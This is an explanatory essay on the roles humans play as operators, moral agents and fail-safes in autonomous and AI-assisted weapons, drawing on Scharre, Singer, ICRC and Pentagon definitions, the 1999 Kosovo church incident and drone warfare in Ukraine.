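# Humans as Fail-Safes and Moral Agents in AI-Driven Military Systems

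## What jobs does a human do when a weapon can choose its own targets?

Autonomous weapons, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have used simple ones for decades, such as guns on warships that shoot down incoming missiles and drones that circle over an area until they detect an enemy radar and then dive into it. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, militaries are now bringing artificial intelligence into targeting and widening the range of things such weapons may attack.

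Governments that buy these weapons usually promise to keep a human in the loop. The promise combines a safety claim, that a person can stop the system when it fails, with a moral claim, that a person rather than a machine should decide whether to use force and answer for that decision. Knowing what the person does during an attack helps test both claims.

### From detection to strike

Suppose an air force wants to destroy an enemy radar. A sensor first has to pick up a signal or a shape that might be the radar. An operator or a computer then tracks it, compares it with known types of equipment and ranks it against other possible targets. The next step is to choose this particular object as the one to attack. The final steps are to time the shot, fire, and guide the weapon through its last seconds of flight.

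The debate is mainly about two of these steps, selecting the target and attacking it. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the report of an expert meeting in March 2016, calls them the "critical functions". Automation of the other steps matters less. A missile may navigate by itself or stay locked on a target, but if a pilot chose the target, the ICRC does not count the missile as an autonomous weapon. It also excludes decision-support systems, which propose or rank targets but leave the formal decision to a person.

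The United States uses a similar definition. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This functional definition depends only on what the weapon does, so a weapon without artificial intelligence can meet it. The 2012 version said "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the new text drops "human", but the directive also defines an operator as a person, so the change makes little difference.

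Under the directive, a weapon that tracks, identifies and homes in on targets by itself is still "semi-autonomous" if an operator selects the individual target or the specific group of targets. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but an officer who sends out a weapon to hit any tank of a certain model has not selected a target, so the weapon is autonomous.

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Paul Scharre's 2016 study for the think tank Center for a New American Security, classes two weapons that home in on radars differently: the American HARM missile as semi-autonomous and the Israeli Harpy as fully autonomous. HARM's crew picks the radar before launch, whereas Harpy's operator picks an area, and the weapon searches it and attacks a radar that fits its programmed criteria.

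Semi-autonomous weapons differ less from autonomous ones than the labels suggest. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, made this point to the interviewer Jordan Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. A fire-and-forget radar-hunting missile flies some distance, switches on its seeker and destroys the radar it detects, and nobody supervises it after launch. The radar could be on the roof of a school. The missile counts as semi-autonomous because of procedures meant to make it likely that the seeker will find only the target the operator chose.

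Not everyone accepts the functional definition. British military doctrine once reserved the word "autonomous" for machines able to understand higher-level intent, which no existing weapon can do. Definitions also differ on simple weapons such as landmines, which the ICRC treats as unsophisticated autonomous weapons but the US Department of Defense excludes from its directive. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Noah Tan (2026) was still writing about the lack of an agreed meaning in July 2026.

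### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting that a system repeats. Scharre distinguishes three positions a person can have relative to it.

A system with a human in the loop waits for a person's approval before each attack. The American C-RAM, which defends bases against rockets and mortar rounds, tracks an incoming round by itself but holds fire until an operator presses a button.

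With a human on the loop, the system attacks on its own while a person watches and can stop it. The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that protects ships, can work this way. Horowitz describes an operator who faces too many incoming missiles and switches on an algorithm that targets and hits them automatically. By Horowitz's count, about 40 militaries have fielded autonomous systems since the early 1980s.

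When a human is out of the loop, nobody can supervise the system or stop it in time once it is active. Harpy is one example, and a newer version of it can search for radars for up to nine hours.

The positions differ in what happens if the person falls asleep. With a human in the loop, the weapon does not attack because it needs the person's approval, while with a human on the loop, the attack goes ahead because the person is not awake to stop it. With a human out of the loop, the person's being awake makes no difference because they cannot intervene.

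Both the second and third positions fall under the American definition of an autonomous weapon, but the second is far more common. The ICRC reports that almost all autonomous weapons in use have an operator who supervises them in real time and can intervene, and that most operate where there are no civilians. Mines are the major exception, and their harm to civilians led states to restrict or ban them.

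The same weapon can also move between positions when someone flips a switch, as on the Phalanx, or when a drone loses its radio link. Horowitz describes Ukrainian drones that can carry on alone if Russian jamming cuts off the pilot in the last kilometre. Whether such a drone counts as an autonomous weapon depends on who chose the target. If the pilot had already locked on to a particular vehicle, the drone is carrying out the pilot's choice, but if it picks a vehicle from a stored library of permitted types, it selects the target itself.

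Officials use this vocabulary often, sometimes more than their own rules warrant. American policy does not require a human in the loop, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. US targeting doctrine nevertheless describes current practice in those terms, and describes future systems in which AI starts actions while humans monitor them, according to Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

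### Three roles and one missile

The loop positions describe when a person can step in. They leave open what the person is there for. Scharre's answer is that operators of today's semi-autonomous weapons fill up to three roles, often all at once:

- As an essential operator, the person does something without which the weapon cannot complete an attack accurately.
- As a moral agent, the person judges whether force is appropriate, for example whether destroying a target is worth the likely harm to bystanders.
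- As a fail-safe, the person can change or halt the attack if the weapon begins to fail, or if circumstances change so that the attack is no longer appropriate.

Scharre's example comes from NATO's air campaign over Kosovo. The original account is in *Why the Next Fighter Will Be Manned, and the One After That* (2015) by Colonel Mike Pietrucha, a US Air Force officer who later reviewed the video from the mission. On 17 April 1999, two F-15E fighters went to attack a mobile early-warning radar in Serbia. One launched an AGM-130, a missile with a 2,000-pound warhead. The aircraft's weapons officer flies the missile by remote control, using the picture from an infrared sensor in its nose.

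The crew had launched the missile on coordinates from the air operations centre, and as it approached they still could not see a radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer. They took the shape for a tower, then realised it was a church. With three seconds left, the weapons officer announced a change of plan and steered the missile into an empty field several hundred metres away. The tape showed the outline of a Serbian Orthodox church and nothing that reviewers could positively identify as a radar.

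The crew filled all three roles in those nine seconds. The weapons officer was an essential operator because the missile needed someone to fly it. The crew acted as moral agents when they judged that the target did not justify the probable destruction of a church. They also served as a fail-safe by watching the weapon in flight and aborting the attack when the scene did not match the plan.

The missile worked properly and went where the crew steered it, but the information they had received was faulty. A human fail-safe can therefore catch mistakes made by other people as well as by machines.

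Pietrucha also describes a hypothetical case that separates the roles more clearly than the real event does. He thinks that if the crew had found the radar right beside the church, they would probably have ditched the missile anyway, because the harm of hitting the church outweighed the gain. In that case the coordinates would be right and the weapon would work perfectly, so the only reason to turn away would be moral.

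Pietrucha was arguing for keeping crews in fighter aircraft and chose a story that flatters them, but it was not an isolated event. Two weeks later, a flight of four aircraft that he led found another church in its crosshairs and ditched its weapons. A second group on the same mission found a car and a busload of nuns at its target location and brought its weapons home. In all three cases, human crews prevented a bad strike at a place where human planners had sent them.

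### What remains when the machine can aim

Unlike the AGM-130, a bomb that steers itself to GPS coordinates doesn't need a human to fly it, so there is no essential operator. But if the bomb has a data link and the crew can see the target area just before impact, they can still decide that the attack is wrong and call it off. Scharre uses this case to show that automation can remove the human's role as essential operator without removing the roles of moral agent and fail-safe.

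The first role is the easiest to automate because it depends only on how well the task is done. If a machine guides a bomb more accurately than a person does, human control only makes the bomb less accurate, and Scharre expects machines to outperform people at many such tasks. The other two roles require different abilities, since a moral agent has to weigh reasons and bear responsibility for the result, and a fail-safe has to cope with situations nobody planned for, where automated systems are weakest.

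Losing the first role also changes the other two. An AGM-130 would probably miss if its operator were inattentive, but a GPS-guided bomb hits whatever is at the coordinates even if its operator isn't paying attention. Once a weapon can hit its target without the person's help, the person must act deliberately to prevent a strike, and may have little time to do so. Scharre concedes that the pressures that lead militaries to automate aiming can also make it harder for the person to act as moral agent or fail-safe.

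A person can also fill one of the two remaining roles, fail-safe and moral agent, without the other, as happens in civilian life. Automation does most of the flying on a modern airliner, and the pilots are there largely as a fail-safe, with no moral dilemma to resolve. Machines keep a patient on life support alive, while people make the moral judgement about whether to continue.

The same split occurs with weapons. A sailor who cuts the power when a ship's gun turns towards a friendly helicopter has to recognise a malfunction, but needs no view about whether any killing is justified. A commander who sends a Harpy to search a stretch of coast may have thought hard about whether destroying radars there is worth the risk to people nearby, but that judgement cannot stop the weapon if it then dives towards a radar on a hospital roof.

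So evidence about one role does not settle the argument about the other. A very reliable weapon would weaken the safety case for keeping a person involved, but it would not address the objection that a machine should never make the decision to kill. Scharre's study focuses on safety. He assumes that militaries could lawfully use some autonomous weapons in limited settings, and examines what happens when those weapons fail.

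The roles of fail-safe and moral agent partly overlap. Scharre's fail-safe also steps in when an attack is "no longer appropriate", which someone has to judge. A sailor can cut the power to a faulty gun on technical grounds alone, but the crew over Serbia needed more than technical grounds to do their job.

### The rules the moral agent has to apply

International humanitarian law, also known as the law of war, governs that judgement, and three of its rules matter most here. Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions require those who plan or decide on an attack to take feasible care to spare civilians.

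In the 1999 case, the rule of distinction protected the church. If there had been a radar next door, as Pietrucha imagined, proportionality would have governed a strike on it. The duty to take precautions was the reason to keep looking at the picture until the end.

In the ICRC's reading, people must carry out these duties and cannot hand them over to a machine. Autonomous weapons make the duties harder to carry out because the user does not know exactly what will trigger a strike, or where or when. Before switching the weapon on, the user therefore has to judge every strike it might make, anywhere in the area and at any time while it is active. This may be manageable for a weapon that targets warships, since a warship remains a military objective, but a civilian truck that soldiers have borrowed is a legitimate target only while they are using it.

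Autonomy thus moves the moral agent's work earlier in the attack. The F-15E crew could see a picture of the church when they made their judgement, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon has to make it before anyone has seen the objects it concerns. Much of the continuing dispute over what "meaningful human control" requires is about whether such an advance judgement is enough.

### Two meanings of fail-safe

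Engineers used the term "fail-safe" long before anyone applied it to soldiers. A fail-safe system moves to the least harmful available state when something breaks. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 62.30-1 Failsafe*, an American rule for automation on ships, requires designers to identify the state with the "least critical consequence". For automatic train control, *49 CFR part 236 subpart I PTC Systems* defines a safe state as one that cannot cause death, injury or damage when the system fails. Scharre's example is a nuclear reactor that drops its control rods into the core and shuts down the reaction without a human decision. Even this safeguard has limits, as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima showed.

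A human fail-safe works differently because the person still has to bring the system to safety after taking over. For example, while Air France Flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic in June 2009, its airspeed sensors froze, and the autopilot disengaged and handed control to the pilots. The aircraft was flying normally, and within eleven seconds the crew had correctly identified the lost instruments. They then made a series of errors that stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died.

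ICRC (2019) notes that civilian safety standards for industrial robots, autopilots and self-driving cars set strict requirements either for human supervision, intervention and deactivation or for a fail-safe.

It can be hard to say what a weapon's safe state is. Scharre has holding fire in mind when he asks whether a weapon that loses contact with its operator will stop attacking or keep attacking, which he calls "fail-deadly". But a ship's gun that stops firing during a missile attack leaves the crew exposed, and a missile already in the air cannot simply stop. Over Serbia the safe state was an empty field, and the weapons officer had to find one and steer the missile into it before it reached the church.

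## Why did Singer expect humans to leave the loop, and was he right?

American forces invaded Iraq in 2003 with a handful of drones and no ground robots. By the end of 2008, the US military owned more than 5,300 drones and had about 12,000 ground robots in Iraq. P. W. Singer, a political scientist at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, interviewed people who built, flew and fought against these machines. He published the results in a 2009 book, *Wired for War*, and adapted two essays from it.

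Singer came to expect that humans would leave the loop, although officials and officers assured the public that they would always stay in it. He thought each practical difficulty of fighting with robots gave armed forces a reason to make an exception. The war in Ukraine has since shown that he was right about several of these difficulties, especially radio jamming. He has been less right about the result so far, because people still choose most of the targets, even though software increasingly flies drones through the last stretch of an attack.

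### A promise and its exceptions

*In the Loop?* (Singer, 2009) reports that Eliot Cohen, a military scholar who had served in the State Department, said people would always want humans in the loop. An Air Force captain wrote much the same in a professional journal. Noah Shachtman, who edited military coverage at *Wired*, thought people repeated this assurance because it kept everyone calm and because soldiers do not like to say that they will outsource shooting to machines. Engineers seemed no more troubled. Singer's *The Ethics Of Killer Apps* cites a 2009 survey of 25 leading figures in robotics, in which 60 per cent foresaw no social, ethical or moral problems from unmanned systems.

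Singer's first objection was historical. People had begun to leave the loop long before anyone armed a robot. In the Second World War the Norden bombsight calculated when a B-17 should drop its bombs, because the sums were too complex for the crew. Since the 1980s the US Navy has defended ships with Aegis, a computer system that has four modes:

- In semi-automatic mode, people work with the system to judge when to shoot and at what.
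- In automatic special mode, people set priorities, such as bombers before fighters, and the computer works out the rest.
- In automatic mode, operators see the data but the system runs without them.
- In casualty mode, the system does whatever it calculates will keep the ship from being hit.

Operators can override Aegis in every mode, but Singer doubted that this gave them much control. He argued that the human's power had shrunk to a veto, and that crews were unwilling to use it against a computer they thought superior. He cited the airliner that USS *Vincennes* shot down in 1988 and the allied aircraft that Patriot batteries shot down in 2003.

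Singer then described the pressures that would shrink the human role further, starting with staffing. Taking the pilot out of an aircraft saves no staff if every aircraft needs a pilot on the ground, so one person has to supervise several machines. The US Army's Future Combat Systems programme planned for two people to oversee ten land robots, which would do more and more by themselves but still need permission to fire. According to Singer, who names no study, operators performed on average 50 per cent worse when they controlled two drones instead of one, even though those drones were neither shooting nor under fire. He expected militaries to respond by giving the machines more autonomy rather than hiring more operators.

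Enemies would add a second pressure to take humans out of the loop. If a robot fires only when a distant operator authorises it, the other side can stop it from firing by cutting the radio link. Officers told Singer that they disliked removing humans, but that a robot "fighting blind" needed a backup plan.

Some attacks also leave no time to ask a human. Singer's first example was C-RAM, which he described as shooting down rockets and mortar rounds without a human command, although in Scharre's later account an operator has to press a button. He also pointed to devices robot makers had built that detect a sniper's shot and point a laser at the shooter. One officer remarked that anything that can hit a man with a laser range finder can hit him with a bullet, and the seconds a person spends deciding may let the sniper get away. Shachtman observed that people object less to a machine firing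 back than to one firing first.

The last pressure was the machines' own success. John Tirpak, the editor of *Air Force Magazine*, expected that once the machines had a record of finding the right targets and using their weapons properly, people would trust them.

Each exception is defensible by itself, but an army that accepts all four keeps a human in the loop only when it has few robots, good radio links, plenty of time and machines it does not yet trust. Thomas Adams, a retired US Army colonel whom Singer quotes, thought the human was already becoming "a supervisor who serves in a fail-safe capacity" in case the system malfunctions. Scharre later treated the fail-safe as one of three roles an operator fills. Adams thought it was the last one left, and he expected people to lose it too, because the coming weapons would be too fast, too small and too numerous for humans to direct.

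Singer also had documents that seemed at odds with the official line. In 2004 Army researchers found that armed ground robots with a "quickdraw" response were much more effective than unarmed ones that had to call for fire. In 2005 the US Joint Forces Command, which then developed concepts for future warfare, forecast in *Unmanned Effects: Taking the Human Out of the Loop* that autonomous robots would be the norm on the battlefield by 2025. In 2006 a working group in the Office of the Secretary of Defense discussed letting autonomous systems destroy weapons but not suspected combatants, which Singer described as shooting at tanks and jeeps but not at the people in them. The next year the Army asked companies to propose a system capable of fully autonomous engagement.

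Singer was more cautious about dates than the Joint Forces Command. In *Wired for War*, a February talk about his book, Singer (2009) said he was reluctant to make long-term projections. He expected people and robots to work in mixed teams. Some human jobs would vanish and others would survive for no good reason, much as toll booths still have operators but lifts don't.

### Three rules for machines he expected to slip their rules

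In *Military Robots and the Laws of War*, Singer (2009) turned from what militaries would do to what they should do, and proposed three principles.

Singer thought it would be very hard to guarantee that a robot could tell civilians from soldiers, so he would let robots use only non-lethal weapons on their own. The same robot might also carry lethal weapons, but its makers should program it so that only a human could authorise their use.

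A robot's right to defend itself should be limited, as a person's is. The Pentagon had already adopted the legal view that its drones had an inherent right of self-defence, and that they could even fire first at an anti-aircraft radar that aimed its beam at them. Singer saw some logic in this but called it "a very dark pathway".

Singer argued that people should answer for what a robot does, with clear records of who had authority, from the designer and maker to the commander in the field. A programmer whose mistake destroys a village should face criminal prosecution. A commander should be responsible if the orders or programs they approved contributed to a war crime, or if a reasonable person could have guessed that the deployment would cause harm. He hoped that naming the responsible people in advance would make them more careful.

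Shortly before setting out these principles, Singer wrote that policymakers and the technology were already eroding the idea of a human in the loop. That forecast concerns what armed forces will do, while the principles set out what they should do, so the two are strictly consistent. Singer also made the principles conditional, saying that states should either ban autonomous armed robots soon or, if they went ahead, hold them to these rules.

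The practical difficulty is greater, because Singer's first principle would deny militaries the exceptions he expected them to find irresistible. A robot that must wait for a human before using lethal force is useless as a weapon once the enemy jams its communications, and it is too slow to answer an incoming missile by shooting at the crewed aircraft that fired it. The first principle also settles most of what the second covers, since a robot that may not kill on its own authority can defend itself only by non-lethal means. If Singer was right about the pressures, armed forces would have to be made to accept these handicaps, and the only means he offered apart from a ban was the threat of prosecution.

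The third principle depends least on keeping a human in the loop, because it applies to the people who designed, approved and deployed the weapon, whether or not anyone was watching when it fired.

### Jamming in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has tested Singer's argument about cut links more thoroughly than anything else, because both sides use huge numbers of drones and jam each other's. A strike near Borysivka, a Russian-held village close to the border, shows how jamming creates pressure to take humans out of the loop. VTC News' Vietnamese article *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* reports that a Russian drone crew had moved into abandoned warehouses there. Two Ukrainian pilots attacked with ordinary drones, but jamming brought both drones down.

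For the third attempt, a pilot known as Lipa flew a Bumblebee, a small quadcopter that can finish an attack by itself. The navigator, Bober, compared the camera picture with a digital map and confirmed the target. Lipa locked on to it and flipped a switch that handed control to the software. The drone dived and lost all contact with its crew near the ground, but it kept the warehouse in view and exploded against an outer wall. Another drone filmed the attack. It is not known whether the explosion hurt anyone.

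Under the American definition, the Bumblebee was semi-autonomous in this attack because people had selected the target, and in that sense the human stayed in the loop. But once the link was lost, nobody could call the drone off. The F-15E crew over Serbia in 1999 recognised a church and steered their missile away with three seconds left. If a Bumblebee's crew lost contact at that moment, they could not divert the drone even if they recognised the church. Terminal guidance, the software that steers a weapon through its final approach, thus leaves the choice of target with a person but can remove the human fail-safe from the end of the attack.

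The military gain is large. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* summarises a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, that draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers. The researchers found that such guidance raised the hit rate of small attack drones from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, so crews who had needed eight or nine drones to destroy a target often needed one or two. One company sells a guidance module for $50 to $100, which gives an army under heavy jamming little reason to do without it.

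A drone can also lose the link to its operator without being jammed. Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал* retells an interview with Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now studies lessons from combat for a Ukrainian drone regiment. He described a longer-range drone called the Hornet, which connects to its operator through a Starlink satellite terminal. A steep dive can turn the antenna away from the satellite and cut the link just as the drone attacks.

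Scharre (2024), in *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare*, notes that electronic warfare units can also locate drone operators, whom the enemy can then attack. A drone that needs less control gives its operators less reason to transmit signals that reveal their position. Singer's 2009 essays did not stress this form of the pressure toward autonomy.

An army can counter jamming while keeping a human in control. Horowitz told Schneider that Ukrainians are also working on drones that trail a fibre-optic cable for kilometres, which keeps the pilot in full control because there is no radio signal to jam. But an enemy can cut the cable. Singer described American ground robots of the Cold War that worked the same way, and remarked that any enemy with a pair of scissors could take them out.

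### One pilot, one drone

Singer's argument about numbers has held up less well. Scharre told the podcast 80,000 Hours that 10,000 drones at the front need about 10,000 people to fly them. The Bumblebee drone at Borysivka had two people, a pilot and a navigator, whereas the plan for Future Combat Systems was two people for ten robots.

Ukraine would like to change this. Its army is smaller than Russia's, and Dnes.bg reports that it sees autonomy as a way to reduce how many decisions each operator has to make and perhaps let one person run several systems. This reasoning is nearly the same as Singer's, but so far Ukraine has mostly solved the problem by training many pilots.

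Militaries already launch large numbers of drones together, but in a true swarm the drones also coordinate with one another, for example by attacking from several directions at once and closing gaps when some are lost. Scharre thinks Ukraine's drones do not cooperate in this way. With a swarm, one person could send out a hundred drones with a single instruction, so the number of drones would no longer depend on the number of pilots. Approving each strike would also be much harder, because the drones would adjust their plan in response to one another faster than anyone could follow.

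The Joint Forces Command's forecast for 2025 was wrong for a related reason. Robots did become normal on the battlefield, but people have steered most of them. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy announced in 2026 that Ukrainian forces had captured a Russian position with only drones and ground robots, and said that ground robots had completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of the year. But CSIS found that in a comparable assault near Lyptsi in December 2024, operators drove the robots by remote control. Of the roughly two million drones Ukraine bought in 2024, 10,000 were enhanced with artificial intelligence. Drones that people fly all the way to the target still cause most of the casualties, according to VTC News.

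Scharre's timetable is slower than the Joint Forces Command's. He told 80,000 Hours that he expects isolated uses of autonomous weapons over the next five to ten years, small swarms after 15 to 20 years, and war too fast for people to manage only after 30 or 40. He expects war in cyberspace to reach that speed much sooner. He thinks the main reason for the delay is that armed forces adopt new technology slowly. The US Air Force, for example, long called its drone crews "pilots" and put them in flight suits, while the Army called its own "operators" and accepted earlier that one person might control several aircraft. Scharre's timetable may still be too slow, because he says artificial intelligence has repeatedly advanced faster than he expected, and an army that is losing soldiers every day adopts new technology faster than one at peace.

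### When there is no time to ask

Missile defence is the strongest case for taking the human out of the loop, and Singer's critics mostly concede it. When a rocket-propelled grenade is flying at an armoured vehicle, a defensive system that waits for a person to approve the shot will fire too late. Ships have the same problem when many missiles arrive at once, which is why the Phalanx has an automatic mode.

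Slower attacks need not have the same effect, unless many arrive at once. Ukraine has a network of microphones called Zvook that recognises drones by their sound at up to 4.8 kilometres and reports them to Delta, the army's battlefield information platform, within 12 seconds, according to The Decoder. A drone flying towards one of these microphones at 180 kilometres an hour would cover that distance in 96 seconds, leaving a defender 84 seconds after the report. That is ample time for a person to decide about one drone. If 20 arrive together and one person has to decide about each of them, that person has about four seconds per drone.

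Scharre expects future raids of thousands of missiles and drones to force defenders to automate. Yet he told 80,000 Hours that warships have had automatic modes since the 1980s but crews have not used them widely in combat. This counts somewhat against Singer, because the exception was available but did not become routine.

Automation also did not spread quickly from defence to attack. Singer called the series of exceptions a slippery slope, but that argument needs evidence that one step leads to the next. Forty years of automatic air defence provide little such evidence, because those systems mostly shoot at missiles and rockets, in places with few civilians, while a person watches.

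Landmines are the better evidence for his side. Most countries could lawfully lay them if they marked and recorded the minefields, but many armies scattered them from the air, and millions stayed in the ground after the fighting ended. On the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2020), Scharre called it "reasonable and defensible" to argue that armies would likewise get permission for narrow uses of autonomous weapons under careful conditions, and then drop the conditions.

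### Which attacks were autonomous?

Tirpak predicted that machines would earn trust by finding the right targets and by using weapons properly. The record from Ukraine is strong on the second. A drone that hits a chosen vehicle 70 or 80 per cent of the time has earned some trust as a guidance system, but its hit rate doesn't show that it can choose the right target. Target recognition has also improved, from a range of 300 metres to about a kilometre in combat, according to CSIS, but a longer range doesn't show that the system rarely misidentifies people or objects.

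Several parties say that drones have nonetheless begun to choose their own targets. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker said that its Scout drone had carried out small-scale autonomous attacks. Scharre wrote in 2024 that nobody had independently verified this, though the technology certainly existed. CSIS found no weapon on the Ukrainian battlefield that could locate, select and attack targets entirely on its own, but much of its evidence dates from 2024, and the technology has advanced since.

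In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones in trucks close to Russian air bases and, by its own count, hit 41 aircraft. Ukrainian officials said that when some drones lost their signal, artificial intelligence kept them on their planned route and their warheads went off automatically once they detected their targets. Even if this is accurate, it is debatable whether the drones selected their own targets. Planners had picked the bases and routes in advance, and aircraft parked at a particular base closely resemble the "specific group of targets" that an operator may choose under the American directive without making the weapon autonomous.

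The Hornet is a harder case. In *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026), Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence publisher Janes, says Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornets towards a rough area more than 100 miles away and use artificial intelligence to direct them on to Russian military targets as they find them. Zhluktenko says the drone stays in contact with its operator by satellite and uses a target lock to finish the attack if contact fails. Both descriptions can be true if a crew member approves each target before the dive. If nobody does, the Hornet is an autonomous weapon under the American definition. Ukraine is using it against supply trucks on roads, and these trucks are far harder to tell from civilian vehicles than a bomber or a warship is.

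Experts quoted in *Without GPS and constant communication*, by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, lean towards the second reading. One sees software selecting and recognising targets in practically every video of long-range strikes on Russian logistics. Another describes an operator guiding a drone to the right area, where it loses contact and searches for the target itself. He still thinks it too early to talk of fully autonomous weapons, and he does not expect the operator to disappear in the short or medium term. His reason is more about safety than ethics. On a 200-kilometre flight, an error could lead the drone to threaten friendly troops or civilians.

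The evidence is weaker where the claimed autonomy is greater. Another drone's camera recorded the Bumblebee finishing an attack on a target that people had chosen. Claims that drones choose their own targets come from a manufacturer, a government at war, and analysts who infer from footage what the software was doing. The analysts may well be right, but a video of a drone hitting a truck looks the same whether or not someone 100 miles away pressed a button first, so the public may not learn when Ukraine or Russia starts letting drones choose their own targets.

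### Where approval costs little

Scharre agrees with Singer that speed and lost communications links can justify an exception to keeping a human in the loop. In the Harvard International Review interview *Evolving Technology, Confidence-Building Measures, and Autonomous Weapons*, he calls them the only two compelling reasons to take a human entirely out of the loop, and adds that the systems built for speed so far have all been defensive, with a person on the loop. Otherwise he would keep the person, because people cope better than software with situations nobody programmed it for and add a layer of safety against accidents.

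This turns Singer's slope into two conditions a commander can check. If the link works and the target is not about to hit anything, waiting for approval takes only a few seconds.

Those seconds matter least when the target is a person on foot. Someone walking at an ordinary pace covers about 14 metres in ten seconds and is usually still in the drone's view. Singer's sniper is an exception, because he can easily get behind a wall in that time. But even then the delay only lets an enemy escape, while in missile defence it may mean losing a ship and its crew.

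Human judgement also matters most when the targets are people on foot. Many fighters wear no uniform, and Scharre doubts that an algorithm could tell a combatant with a rifle from a farmer guarding his land, or a real surrender from a feigned one. He concludes that autonomous weapons that target people would do harm that far outweighs their military value, and proposes that states ban them before they are widely used.

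Competition could still weaken this reply. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, asked how the United States would respond if its rivals "go to Terminators" whose decisions were bad but faster. Taking a few seconds to approve each strike may matter little in a single attack, but the delays could add up over a whole campaign against an opponent who doesn't wait for approval. Scharre takes this worry seriously and compares it to high-frequency trading, where firms had to automate because their competitors had. He does not know how anyone would limit the speed of warfare.

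Jamming is the more immediate problem, because it affects drones that hunt infantry as much as drones that hunt tanks. A target lock helps, since the operator can approve the attack while the picture is still good and let the drone finish it. This suits a target like a warehouse, whose status does not change during the dive, but a soldier can drop his rifle and raise his hands to surrender. If the link has already failed, the operator cannot see him do it.

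## How does a human fail-safe limit the damage when a weapon goes wrong?

A small attack drone that loses its link can complete at most one wrong attack, because it destroys itself with its only warhead. A weapon with many rounds can repeat the mistake until someone stops it or it runs out of ammunition. The safety argument for a human fail-safe is largely about limiting that repetition, and it applies even to a weapon that is lawful and accurate most of the time. Defense One's 2015 opinion piece *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* describes a weapon that performs perfectly 99.99 per cent of the time but fails very badly the rest of the time.

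### Damage potential

Scharre defines a system's damage potential as the harm it could do before a person can correct a failure. This grows with the hazard of the task and the time between failure and correction. A weapon with 2,000-pound bombs is more hazardous than one with a taser, and a weapon that hunts people endangers civilians more than one that hunts tanks. The time to correction depends on whether the weapon waits for approval, how long messages take to arrive and how quickly the operator realizes that something is wrong. The weapon's rate of fire, ammunition and range determine how much harm it can do in that time.

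Scharre imagines four weapons whose seekers all mistake friendly radars for enemy ones. A HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes and can destroy one friendly radar, after which the crew can choose not to fire another missile. A Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours, so it is more likely to come across a friendly radar. It can also destroy only one, but its operators may be unable to recall other Harpies already in the air.

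The remaining two weapons are hypothetical drones that carry several missiles and return to base. One sends a controller a picture of each radar and waits for approval, so a controller who notices the fault can refuse every attack. The other fires on its own. It could stay in the air for 8 to 24 hours, fly thousands of miles and keep attacking friendly radars until it ran out of missiles. All four seekers are equally accurate, so we could not tell from the error rate alone how much more dangerous the last weapon is.

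Suppose a gun attacks a new target every five seconds and has begun to treat friendly vehicles as hostile. If a supervisor needs 30 seconds to notice the fault and stop it, the gun will make about six mistaken attacks in that time (30 ÷ 5). If the gun has to wait for approval before each attack, the operator can refuse all six.

A software flaw in one gun is probably present in every gun of the same type. If fifty of these guns failed together, each with its own supervisor, they would make about 300 wrong attacks in the same half minute. People also make fatal mistakes, but Scharre thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of soldiers would make the same mistake at once. This protection is weaker if the soldiers all rely on the same faulty display.

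### Accidents that testing misses

Better engineering and testing make failures rarer, but the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that in some systems they can never prevent every accident. The parts of such a system interact in ways that nobody foresaw, and they are tightly coupled, which means there is "no slack or buffer or give" between them. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, quotes this definition in *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016). In a tightly coupled system, a small fault can spread before anyone works out what is happening. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they are bound to happen eventually, even if they are rare.

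The standard example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which Scharre retells from Perrow's book. A leaking seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, so no water got through. A repair tag hid the light that would have shown the valve was closed. The reactor shut itself down, but the core was still hot and the pressure rose. A relief valve opened, as it should have, but then stuck open. Its indicator light also failed.

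All this took 13 seconds. The operators discovered the closed valve after eight minutes and the open one after two hours and 20 minutes. They had the authority to intervene throughout, but they did not know what to correct. A weapon's operator often has an easier task, because stopping the weapon from firing may limit the harm even if nobody understands the fault, whereas a hot reactor core still needs cooling.

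Testing can also miss a condition that everyone knows about. When eight F-22 fighters crossed the International Date Line on their first deployment to the Pacific, all their computer systems shut down. The size of the software is another obstacle. According to figures Scharre cites, rigorous testing has in some cases cut software errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines of code. At that rate, the more than 20 million lines in an F-35 fighter would still contain at least 2,000 errors. Many of these may be harmless, but an enemy has good reason to look for the ones that aren't.

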